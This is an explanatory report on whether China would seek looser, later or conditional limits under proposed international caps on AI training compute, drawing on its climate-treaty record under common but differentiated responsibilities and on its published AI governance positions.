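# Common but differentiated responsibilities and China's climate-treaty stance as a precedent for AI compute caps

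## Background: the climate principle and the proposed limits on AI compute

Common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) is a principle of international environmental law. It holds that all states share a duty to address a global problem, but that each state's obligations depend on its contribution to the problem and its means of dealing with it. Since 1992 China has used the principle to accept common goals on climate and ozone while taking on obligations that are lighter than those of industrialised countries, take effect later, or depend on others supplying money and technology.

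Researchers who fear that very capable AI could escape human control have drafted treaties that would limit the computing power developers may use to build it. Such a compute cap would achieve little without China, whose AI industry is second only to that of the United States. No state has yet negotiated such a treaty, but the environmental treaties show how China bargains over limits that affect its own growth. They suggest that it might seek a differentiated compute obligation, meaning a limit that is looser, later or conditional for some countries.

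### The principle and its two grounds

In 1992 governments wrote common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) into the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a binding treaty adopted in New York in May, and the Rio Declaration, a non-binding text adopted at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June. Principle 7 of the declaration bases states' differentiated responsibilities on their "different contributions to global environmental degradation". In the same principle, developed countries acknowledge a particular responsibility because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and "the technologies and financial resources they command". Under Article 3.1 of the convention, parties should protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should take the lead. Past emissions appear in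 the convention's preamble but not in that article.

The principle therefore rests on two grounds, contribution and capability. The first holds that countries that did more to cause the problem owe more. Claims about historical responsibility rest on this ground, and a country's past contribution stays the same when it becomes rich. Under the second, countries with more money and technology owe more, so a country's duties grow as it develops. The choice between the two was contentious from the start. At Rio the United States in effect accepted capability and rejected contribution. It stated for the record that it accepted a leadership role for developed countries because of their wealth and expertise, but rejected any reading of Principle 7 that implied legal liability or reduced the responsibilities of developing countries.

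In 1992 the distinction between contribution and capability hardly mattered for China. It was poor and its cumulative emissions were small beside those of the United States and Europe, so both grounds gave it a light duty. China has since become a major industrial and technological power, and it overtook the United States in annual carbon dioxide emissions in the mid-2000s. Its duties on the capability ground therefore increase as it grows. The contribution ground gives it a lighter duty, because the United States still has the larger cumulative total. The 2015 Paris Agreement moved the formula towards capability by adding that states apply it "in the light of different national circumstances", which can change over time.

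The same split would appear in a compute treaty. American companies have trained most of the largest AI models, so a rule based on contribution would put the heavier duty on the United States, while a rule based on capability would give China duties similar to those of the United States and far heavier than almost every other country's. A treaty that copies the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" without choosing between contribution and capability would leave both readings open.

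Most of the evidence comes from five environmental agreements. China entered all of them as a developing country, but the commitments expected of it were quite different in each.

| Agreement | What it asked of China |
|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 (ozone) | Phase out the same chemicals as developed countries, after a ten-year grace period |
| Climate convention, 1992 | Report emissions and run national climate programmes, with no numerical limit |
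| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | No emission limit |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Write its own climate pledge, a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and renew it every five years |
| Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, 2016 | Freeze hydrofluorocarbons, a group of coolant gases that warm the climate, from 2024 and then cut them on a later schedule than developed countries |

### What a compute cap would count

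Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. A common approximation is six times the number of adjustable parameters the model uses for each token (a fragment of text), times the number of tokens in training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

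FLOP, a total number of operations, is easily confused with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), a speed. Speed is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which performs up to 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Sixteen such chips running at full speed for a week perform about 10^22 operations. A treaty can limit the total for one training run, the computing speed of a site, or the number of chips a country holds, and each limit would affect China differently.

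Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would rather limit what a finished model can do than the compute used to train it, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. Compute can be measured in advance and, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains, it corresponds to performance, though performance sometimes jumps unexpectedly. States can also find the hardware, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few firms can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and that only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines.

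A fixed compute cap becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a run at the cap would match what once took 27 times as much compute. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) concludes that a cap alone would not pause AI development, even if set below the level in common use, because data and algorithms would keep improving. A treaty therefore needs a way to revise the cap, and whoever controls that process will have much of the power over the treaty. For a country deciding whether to join, who holds that power may matter as much as the initial cap.

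The effect of a cap also depends on how compute is counted. Aguirre's proposal, described below, would count a larger model's training compute toward the total for any "distilled" model, meaning one that learns from the larger model's outputs, in addition to the distilled model's own. A laboratory that narrowed the gap by learning from a leader's models would therefore have the leader's compute added to its own models' totals.

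### The published caps

Existing laws use compute thresholds to determine which models receive scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The proposals discussed here go further and would prohibit training above a set amount of compute. No government has adopted any of them.

The earliest of these drafts are among the strictest. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set a moratorium at 10^24 FLOP, with regulation from 10^21 upwards. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) recommended the same ceiling, roughly the scale of the original ChatGPT, but would allow a single multinational laboratory to train above it. Two years later, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also chose 10^24, and added a limit of 10^23 on further training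 of models that exist when the agreement takes effect. They counted between 50 and 100 models already above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3.

The figure of 10^25 has a weaker basis, because *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions it only as an example of the ceilings found in regulatory proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten later listed it as that paper's strict threshold. They also attribute a strict limit of 10^27 to *A Narrow Path* (2025), a plan by Miotti and others, so the caps associated with Miotti differ by a factor of a thousand. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, also uses 10^27 in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, with a second limit on how fast a system may run.

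| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Oversight begins at | Same limit for every country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | Yes, for each party |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Yes, for each party |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (example) | None given | Yes for training; chip quotas may differ by buyer |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | One figure, with no variation by country in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison |
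| Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Yes, though the United States acts first |

None of these drafts gives a developing country a higher training ceiling or a grace period. The strict caps are meant to prevent even one training run above the ceiling anywhere, so exempting a single capable country would defeat their purpose. The climate, by contrast, can absorb some exceptions, because each tonne of carbon dioxide does the same small harm wherever it comes from.

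Other parts of the texts still treat countries unequally. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, the United States and China are the founding members of an Executive Council, and each holds a veto. Inspectors from both countries must approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, wherever it takes place. The council's members also fund the regular budget. This is a kind of differentiation, but it makes China a manager of the system rather than a country asking for lighter terms.

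Aguirre's sequence is closer to the climate model. The US government would first ask companies to stop runs above the limit, then introduce licensing at home, then negotiate an agreement with China and any other country able to make advanced chips. The first step resembles the convention's demand that developed countries take the lead, but its terms are less generous. The United States could lift its pause if others declined to follow, and the request would also cover foreign companies that use American-made chips. Countries that signed the agreement would have to hold their own chip manufacturers to requirements at least as strong as the American ones.

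Al Ramiah and colleagues leave the most room for a Chinese claim. They would limit chip sales by buyer and destination, in quantities that reflect "safety, geopolitical, and developmental considerations". Developmental considerations could help China, but geopolitical ones could just as easily count against it. Their examples of countries that would allocate production quotas include the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but not China.

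### The gap between the United States and China

How far China trails the United States depends heavily on what one measures. The gap is smallest in the models. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

The gap in hardware is far greater. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public data on more than 500 systems and found that the United States had about 75 per cent of their total computing performance and China 15 per cent. More recent evidence suggests a wider gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI in which China has 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 5.5 per cent. The two shares are not directly comparable, because the first measures the performance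 of known supercomputers and the second counts chips.

The same is true of the largest individual sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to estimate the capacity of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest AI data centres in China. They put its capacity in November 2026 at roughly 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the campus at about 81,000 H100-equivalents and projects 141,000 in early 2028.

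Huawei lags behind Nvidia even though China has plenty of electricity. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, attribute the lag to US export controls, which limit both the quality and the number of Huawei's chips, and estimate that the company will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

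All of this understates what Chinese companies can use, because they also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the capacity China reaches through foreign cloud services at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. A treaty would assign this capacity to the host countries if it counted chips by territory, but to China if it counted them by user. Climate negotiators face the same problem with emissions from goods made in one country and consumed in another.

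Whether a common cap would preserve the gap depends first on how high it is. If each site ran at 40 per cent of its peak speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, Horinger would reach 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours and 10^25 in under four days. Colossus 2 would take roughly half an hour and six hours. Either country could therefore train up to a low cap whenever it liked, which would come close to erasing the American hardware advantage for new models. Scher and colleagues accept this, and list the loss of the US technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. A cap of 10^27 would leave most of the gap in place, because Colossus 2 would need about 25 days to reach it and Horinger about a year.

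A limit on training would also let the country with more chips put more AI to work, since Scher and colleagues would allow existing chips to keep running existing models. Limits on the number of chips would raise the issue of unequal holdings most directly. If negotiators took current holdings as the baseline, the treaty would make the present ratio law. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as an example of numerical caps, is an uncomfortable precedent. It allowed Japan three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to each of Britain and the United States, and Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934.

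China could object to a limit of that kind on the contribution ground, arguing that it has built less and that others should not fix its share when export controls have made it small. This is an inference from China's conduct in environmental treaties, not a documented demand about compute. The argument would be much weaker against a low training ceiling, because China would give up less than the United States. A drafter therefore needs to find out whether a common limit would freeze the gap and whether China would respond by claiming differentiated duties.

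## Establishing what China has asked for on AI so far

A forecast that China would claim a looser or later compute limit should start from what it has already asked for. The Chinese government has published positions on AI governance since 2023, but nobody has yet offered it a compute cap. Its statements therefore concern AI in general and need sorting before they can support a forecast.

China has asked for access to technology, including chips, models, training and money, and for seats and influence in the bodies that write the rules. A treaty could grant both and still apply the same compute cap to every country, so only a request for lighter limits would amount to a demand for a differentiated compute obligation.

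Who makes a claim, and for whom, also matters. A foreign ministry text commits the government in a way that a professor's report does not, even if the professor works at a state university. China also often speaks for the Global South (developing countries as a group). When it asks for help for those countries, it may be presenting itself as a provider of that help.

### The official record

China set out its main positions on AI in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), which President Xi Jinping announced that October. In it, China asserts that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. China also opposes technology monopolies, exclusive blocs and unilateral coercive measures that cut AI supply chains, a description that would cover American export controls on chips. It wants developing countries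 to have more representation in AI governance, and it supports UN discussions on creating an international AI body.

The initiative contains no request for lighter limits, but a country seeking a later or looser limit could quote China's call for consensus to form step by step, with full respect for differences between national policies. Two other passages would help opponents of such a limit. China asks for "equal rules" (规则平等) for all countries, which on a plain reading means the same rules for everybody, although it may only mean an equal part in making them. It also asks all countries, and major powers in particular, to be prudent in developing and using military AI. That puts a heavier duty on major powers, and Xi describes China as a major country.

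Since then China has mostly repeated these positions. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors. In November 2025 China's contribution to a UN commission on science and technology reproduced the text of the 2023 initiative.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 moved from stating principles to proposing work. According to *China's vision for global AI governance*, by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), the plan focuses on capacity building, technical exchanges, standards, training and dialogue. Tao (2025), in *South-South cooperation*, also finds that both the initiative and the plan stress helping developing countries build AI capacity. Most of these proposals concern access to AI.

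Xi appeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time on 17 July 2026. *Chinese President Xi Jinping urges equitable development at Shanghai AI forum* (Lim and Lim, 2026) reports that he promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years. He also offered AI cooperation centres with regional groupings such as ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. He said this was partly to prevent "new historical injustice in AI". The phrase recalls the climate argument that rich countries owe something for their past emissions, but Xi was describing a future in which poor countries go without AI, and he offered China as one of the providers of a remedy.

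The day before the speech, representatives of 29 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia, signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The UN Secretary-General attended the signing, and the number of signatories later rose to 38. Premier Li Qiang had proposed such a body a year earlier, in terms that Asia Times calls vague, and it now has a legal form and a headquarters in Shanghai. WAICO is the strongest expression so far of China's claim to a voice, because China hosts it and many developing countries have joined. Press accounts of its founding mention no limits on models or chips.

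Later that month China submitted a position paper on cyber governance to a UN meeting in New York. Tao and Sun (2026) describe it in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*, written for the state-run Global Times. China said that every country has the right to choose its own AI path and products, and that no country should have to take sides. In a compute negotiation, China could use this right to argue for limits that each country sets for itself, or for no limit at all. This is an inference, since the paper is about cyber security. China also proposed in the paper a single global standard for testing the cyber risks of large AI models, so it favours common rules for at least some purposes.

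| Statement or act | Access to technology | Voice in rule-making | Lighter limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Equal right to develop AI; no monopolies or blocked supply chains | More say for developing countries; UN discussions on an AI body | None |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Capacity building, training, technical exchanges | Cooperation on standards; dialogue | None reported |
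| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | 5,000 training places; cooperation centres | Support for the new organisation | None reported |
| Founding of WAICO, July 2026 | Cooperation among members | An organisation with its seat in Shanghai | None reported |
| UN position paper, July 2026 | Free choice of AI path and products; no monopolies | New international rules for cyberspace | None reported |

There is no official evidence for the last column. On this record, China has not asked for a higher compute ceiling, a grace period or a conditional limit, either for itself or for developing countries in general. This is weak evidence of what it will ask for later, because countries usually seek exemptions only after somebody has proposed a rule. A drafter therefore cannot infer from China's silence that it would accept the same duties as other countries.

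### The climate principle in Chinese writing on AI

The Chinese text of the 2023 initiative does not contain 共同但有区别的责任, the fixed Chinese phrase for common but differentiated responsibilities. Two Chinese-language web searches for the phrase in writing on AI also found no official document that uses it. Two searches may have missed a speech or ministry paper, but the phrase should have been easy to find if it were a regular part of China's AI diplomacy.

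Experts have used the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities at least once, in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Zeng, Wang and colleagues wrote the paper for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and the contributors included staff of Chinese companies, state institutes and foreign universities. One of the paper's models is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments.

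They would also base each country's AI obligations on its development level, technological capacity and "governance foundation", citing as precedents CBDR in the climate convention and the World Trade Organization's special treatment of developing countries. They argue that AI governance does not reflect "the principle of differentiated responsibility", and that developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens while having little influence on decisions.

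This version of the principle bases a country's duties on its capability, not its past training runs. The developers with the most advanced technology would be responsible for assessing and governing the risks of frontier models. Zeng and colleagues do not say which group China belongs to. But China's best models are only months behind the American ones, so a rule based on technological capacity could easily give it heavier duties than most countries. A Chinese negotiator who wanted lighter terms would do better to argue that duties should depend on past contribution, a basis the report leaves out.

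Zeng and colleagues also recommend international rules for computing power, data, algorithms and chips, to reduce misuse at the source and make access fairer. In an emergency, they want countries to act together to suspend hazardous research or halt a dangerous deployment. But they propose no numerical limit on compute and do not apply differentiated duties specifically to computing power. Their report shows that Chinese experts consider the climate principle suitable for AI, but it does not commit the government.

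Other Chinese authors draw different lessons from the climate regime. Mou and Yuan (2026), in *From Science to Politics*, use it as a model for AI governance as a whole. They argue that scientific consensus on climate change led to political action and that AI is following the same path. They therefore want states to create a similar international body for AI, conclude a global agreement and adopt common standards. The abstract does not mention differentiated duties and ends by calling for a unified plan of action.

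A consultation draft from Alibaba and Tsinghua University shows how someone could argue for lighter duties without using the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities". In *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* (Global AI governance and the Chinese approach), Gu, Liu and colleagues (2024) count China among the developing countries that trail the United States in core AI capabilities, and expect the gap to last for some time. They warn that premature regulation would hold back the industry, and argue that failing to develop is the greatest risk. They also call China one of the front-runners in AI. A negotiator might want to use both descriptions, the first to argue for delaying limits and the second to claim a large role in writing the rules. Alibaba trains large models, so it has a commercial interest in light regulation.

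Some scholars recommend gentler treatment only for countries much weaker than China. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, recommend "phased governance pathways for capacity-constrained countries". They note that many small island states and other countries with little capacity depend on regulatory templates from UNESCO or regional bodies. They treat China mainly as one of three powers, with the United States and the European Union, whose rules other countries must adapt to. Yet their Fudan University colleagues Zhang and Chen (2026), in *“主权人工智能”在“全球南方”的兴起及中国的合作应对* (on sovereign AI in the Global South), call China a "natural member" of the Global South. China can thus claim solidarity with developing countries without claiming their exemptions, at least while nobody is negotiating such exemptions.

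At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, explicitly spoke against early regulation. Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, quotes him as saying that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning". He argued that countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy. On the same panel, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, a leading Chinese scholar of AI governance, called for international consensus and compatible national rules.

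### The Trump-Xi meetings of 2026

Xi met President Donald Trump three times between May and November 2026, and a fourth meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. These talks show what China accepts when it deals with the United States on its own rather than alongside developing countries.

AI was on the agenda for the May meeting in Beijing. McGuire wrote beforehand in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026) that the two governments were reportedly considering a dialogue on AI safety. In September they agreed in Washington to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts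 thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described extends a 2024 understanding between the two countries that a human, and never an AI, would decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

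As reported, all these commitments apply to both countries on the same terms. China's acceptance of them shows that it does not insist on differentiation in every AI agreement. But an incident channel and a promise about military decisions require neither country to give up computing power, so they are poor evidence of how China would respond to a limit on training or chips. None of the three meetings is known to have produced such a limit.

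The United States made the plainest refusal of global rules in this period. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) reports that Trump promised in Shenzhen to block any "globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent added that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead. While the United States holds that position, China can support global governance in principle without having to decide whether it would accept a limit on its own models.

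China could still come to want such a limit for its own safety if it took seriously the risk that AI escapes human control. In the 2023 initiative, it called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Zeng and colleagues go further and want states to agree to address this risk jointly, because uncontrollable risks could threaten human survival. Neither text proposes a compute cap.

### Two readings of Beijing's equity language

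Observers disagree about whether China means what it says about equality in AI. One view is that Beijing sincerely wants the technology distributed more fairly. Xiao, at Tsinghua University's CISS, argues that AI governance should address development as well as security, because AI could improve health care, farming and education in the Global South. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026) presents China as a supplier of international public goods, mainly open-source models, training and digital infrastructure.

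Yang (2026) reports similar views in *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide*, written for the state-run China Daily. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan warns that developing countries send their data abroad for processing while the profits stay in the North. Hernán Borisonik, an Argentine visiting scholar at Fudan, considers China's initiatives an effective way to reduce such inequality. These people all work at or have ties to Chinese universities. Asia Times, which has no such tie, also calls Xi's appeal to the Global South "genuine and well-timed".

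The other reading is that China uses the language of equity to bargain. McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Joe Biden's National Security Council, argues that Beijing uses safety talks to seek technology it needs to catch up. His main evidence is the two governments' 2024 AI dialogue. He writes that the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip export controls. He expects China to treat any limit on its AI as arms control, which it has long resisted, and to reject constraints that would stop it from catching up.

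The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* (2026), from an Australian think tank, is similarly sceptical and describes Li Qiang's 2025 speech as designed to appeal to the Global South. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American advisory firm, stresses a more commercial motive. He told Lim and Lim that Beijing wants to rally partners while competing with Washington over whose models other countries adopt.

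McGuire's account of the 2024 dialogue is the most concrete evidence in this dispute, but it describes one meeting from one side, and McGuire worked for the government whose export controls China was criticizing. The episode is also consistent with China being sincere, because a government that really believed in an equal right to develop AI would also object to export controls that deny China that right. China's complaints therefore don't show whether it is acting on principle or out of self-interest.

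Better evidence would be China acting against its own interests. It might, for example, accept less so that poorer countries received more, or keep pressing their claims after the United States had relaxed its controls. Neither has happened. Offering 5,000 training places costs little and may win Chinese companies new customers. Bessent's remark that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it may buy under licence, does not quite fit McGuire's account. China may value access to second-tier American chips less than he supposes, because it is building its own.

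The difference matters to a drafter because it affects which terms might persuade China to accept a cap. If the equity language is sincere, Beijing should value terms that give developing countries access and a voice, even where China itself gains nothing from them. If McGuire is right, Beijing would care mainly about terms that narrow the American lead. A low common cap would do that without special treatment for China, so his premises suggest that Beijing might accept equal duties if the cap were low enough. McGuire does not draw this inference. He thinks that China would be unlikely to honour such an agreement and that nobody could verify whether it had.

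## Deciding which countries carry which duties

A treaty that gives countries unequal duties needs a way to decide which countries get which duties. Drafters can name the countries in a list, let each country declare its own status, or apply a numerical test such as income per person. The 1992 climate convention (UNFCCC) used a list. The 2015 Paris Agreement lets countries declare their own status. The ozone treaty uses a numerical test, giving extra time to developing countries whose use of the controlled chemicals was below a set amount per person. For China, the method mattered more than the wording of the principle, because the convention's list exempted China from any binding emissions limit even after it became the world's largest emitter.

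### How the 1992 lists froze

Annex I of the convention lists the countries that belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, in 1992, along with Russia and other former communist states in Europe. All other countries, including China, are non-Annex I countries. Annex II lists the richer Annex I countries, which must provide finance. The current list, published with the convention (United Nations, 1992), names 23 countries and the European Economic Community.

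The negotiators never set criteria for belonging to either annex. Countries placed themselves in them, and the result only broadly matched OECD membership (Rajamani 2026, *Untangling the Gordian knot*). The treaty then made these choices hard to undo, because a country can move only with its own approval. Other governments therefore could not move China up without its consent. A country that grew rich also had little reason to volunteer, since moving up would bring new duties and few benefits.

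Few countries have changed their place in the convention's annexes. In the UNFCCC's *Amendments to the List in Annex I* (1997), the parties replaced Czechoslovakia with its two successor states and added Croatia, Slovenia, Liechtenstein and Monaco, noting that the countries concerned had agreed. Malta asked to join Annex I, and the parties agreed in the UNFCCC's *Amendment to Annex I to the United Nations Framework Convention* (2009). Cyprus cited Malta's example two years later in the UNFCCC's *Letter dated 18 May 2011 from Cyprus and the European Union* (2011). None of these countries was a large emitter. Turkey instead asked to leave Annex II, and the parties agreed in the UNFCCC's *Amendment to the list in Annex II*, in force since June 2002. Mexico and South Korea have joined the OECD since 1992 but remain outside Annex I.

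Kyoto's list of targets, Annex B, was harder still to change. An amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the parties have accepted it. The United Nations' *Amendment to Annex B of the Kyoto Protocol* (2006) has 30 acceptances and would need 144 of the 192 parties. Depledge (2009), in *The road less travelled*, concluded that countries could in principle move between annexes, but that burdensome procedures and political disputes made it difficult. She argued for relaxing the rules on Annex B so that new countries could take on targets.

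### The Berlin Mandate and the Kyoto exemption

In April 1995 the convention's parties met in Berlin, agreed that the existing commitments were inadequate, and opened negotiations on a protocol. Their decision, known as the Berlin Mandate, instructed negotiators to set numerical emission limits for Annex I countries and to "not introduce any new commitments" for other countries (reprinted in Morrissey 1996, *Global Climate Change*, a briefing for the US Congress).

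The parties gave three reasons in the text: developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, emissions per person in developing countries were still relatively low, and developing countries' share of emissions would have to grow to meet their social and development needs. According to the India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1*, developing countries also argued that they had less money to pay for cuts and that ending poverty came first.

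This settled China's position more than two years before governments met in Kyoto. Negotiators could not discuss even a small or delayed Chinese target, because their instructions excluded any new commitment for China. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set targets for Annex I countries and none for China. The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities did not require that outcome, since a loose target for China, or one that began ten years later, would also have been differentiated.

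The mandate also had no rule for ending the exemption. Morrissey reports complaints in 1996 that developing countries had no route into Annex I as their economies and emissions grew. Tim Wirth, the US under secretary of state for global affairs, supported what he called "graduation to compliance", but the parties never agreed on when or how a country would graduate.

### What the exemption cost

Before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, the US Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), known as the Byrd-Hagel resolution, advised against signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set new limits for Annex I countries without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries within the same compliance period. It named China first among the developing countries. The resolution passed 95 to 0 on 25 July 1997. It did not bind the president, but a treaty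 needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

The debate in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) shows that some of the resolution's supporters would have accepted unequal duties, but not a treaty under which China promised nothing. Robert Byrd denied that he wanted identical limits and said that fair goals "should be based on a country's level of development". He said China's first commitment could be "relatively modest" as long as it was binding and began at once. John Kerry said that a country short of money or technology could take two, three, five or more years longer to reach its goal.

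Other senators opposed any treaty. Chuck Hagel, the other main sponsor, questioned whether global warming was a problem. China's exemption gave senators who doubted the science and senators who accepted it a reason to vote the same way. If China had accepted a small target, the 95 senators might have split, though Kyoto could still have failed on the economic condition.

President George W. Bush repeated both objections when he rejected the protocol. In his *Letter to Members of the Senate on the Kyoto Protocol* (Bush 2001), he opposed it because it exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the US economy. He cited the 95-0 vote as proof of a consensus. Three months later, in his *Remarks on Global Climate Change* (Bush 2001), he complained that China, the second largest emitter, was "entirely exempted". The exemption was one of several grounds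 for rejection, as he also called the targets arbitrary and objected that Kyoto left out soot and ground-level ozone.

The Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian advocacy group, answered Bush in *Look who's talking!*, arguing that the population centres he had named contributed insignificantly to greenhouse gas emissions. That was a fair point about emissions per person but not about China's total. Hagel had predicted that China would emit more than the United States by 2015. It did so in 2006, two years before Kyoto's first targets applied, and was therefore the largest emitter throughout the protocol's first commitment period.

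### Was the exemption fair in 1997?

The exemption was easy to defend on the figures of the time. China's economic output per person in 1997 was about $800, roughly one-fortieth of the US level. It emitted a little under 3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, against about 20 in the United States. As in 1992, both contribution and capability supported a light duty, and an immediate cut would have placed a burden on very poor people for a problem that others had mostly caused.

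The same comparison looks quite different now. In *A Matter of principle*, a December 2025 study published with the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank, Van Schaik, Dams and Pauw put China's 2024 output per person at nearly 12,300 euros, compared with more than 39,700 in the European Union. They expected China to pass the World Bank's high-income threshold within a few years. China emits between 8 and 9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, more than the EU and about three-fifths of the American level.

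| | 1997 | Mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|
| China's output per person | About $800, one-fortieth of the US figure | Nearly 12,300 euros, about three-tenths of the EU figure |
| China's carbon dioxide per person | Just under 3 tonnes, about one-seventh of the US figure | 8 to 9 tonnes, about three-fifths of the US figure |
| China's rank in total emissions | Second | First, with nearly a third of the world total |

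China can still make a case for lighter duties than the richest countries. It ranked only 25th in emissions per person in 2022, and van Schaik and colleagues cite World Bank data showing that about 17 per cent of its people lived on less than $6.85 a day in 2021. But these facts support a lighter duty rather than none. The parties erred in 1995 by leaving the exemption open-ended when they knew China was growing fast. If they had agreed on a level of income or emissions at which it would end, they could have protected China while it was poor without reopening the question of its status later.

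### Why China keeps the label

China now has more to lose from claiming developing-country status than it did in 1997, because the claim irritates European governments and some poorer countries. Van Schaik and colleagues examined why China still makes it, using published research in Chinese and European languages and eight background interviews. They conclude that Beijing treats the status as a matter of principle but is willing to negotiate over the benefits that come with it.

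Their explanation is partly historical. Chinese leaders have identified the People's Republic with the developing world since its early years, notably when Premier Zhou Enlai addressed Asian and African governments at Bandung in 1955. Xi Jinping has said that China "will always be" a member of the developing countries. Van Schaik and colleagues read this as a statement about which countries China sides with and its right to classify itself. As an economic claim, it contradicts the Communist Party's own plan to make China a mid-level developed country by 2035.

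American pressure seems to have hardened China's position. In March 2023 the US House of Representatives passed the PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act, which would have required the State Department to oppose China's developing-country status in international organisations. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that this was not for the United States to decide. Van Schaik and colleagues suggest that the bill may have prompted Xi to start using the word "always", though they note that Foreign Minister Wang Yi had used it in 2020.

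Their main evidence that the benefits are negotiable comes from trade. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) declare their own status, and those that declare themselves developing countries can claim "special and differential treatment", such as longer deadlines and looser rules. In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced that China would "not seek any new special and differential treatment" in current or future WTO negotiations. Because the pledge covers only new treatment, China keeps its developing-country status and the benefits it had already won, and it gives up little unless WTO members conclude new agreements.

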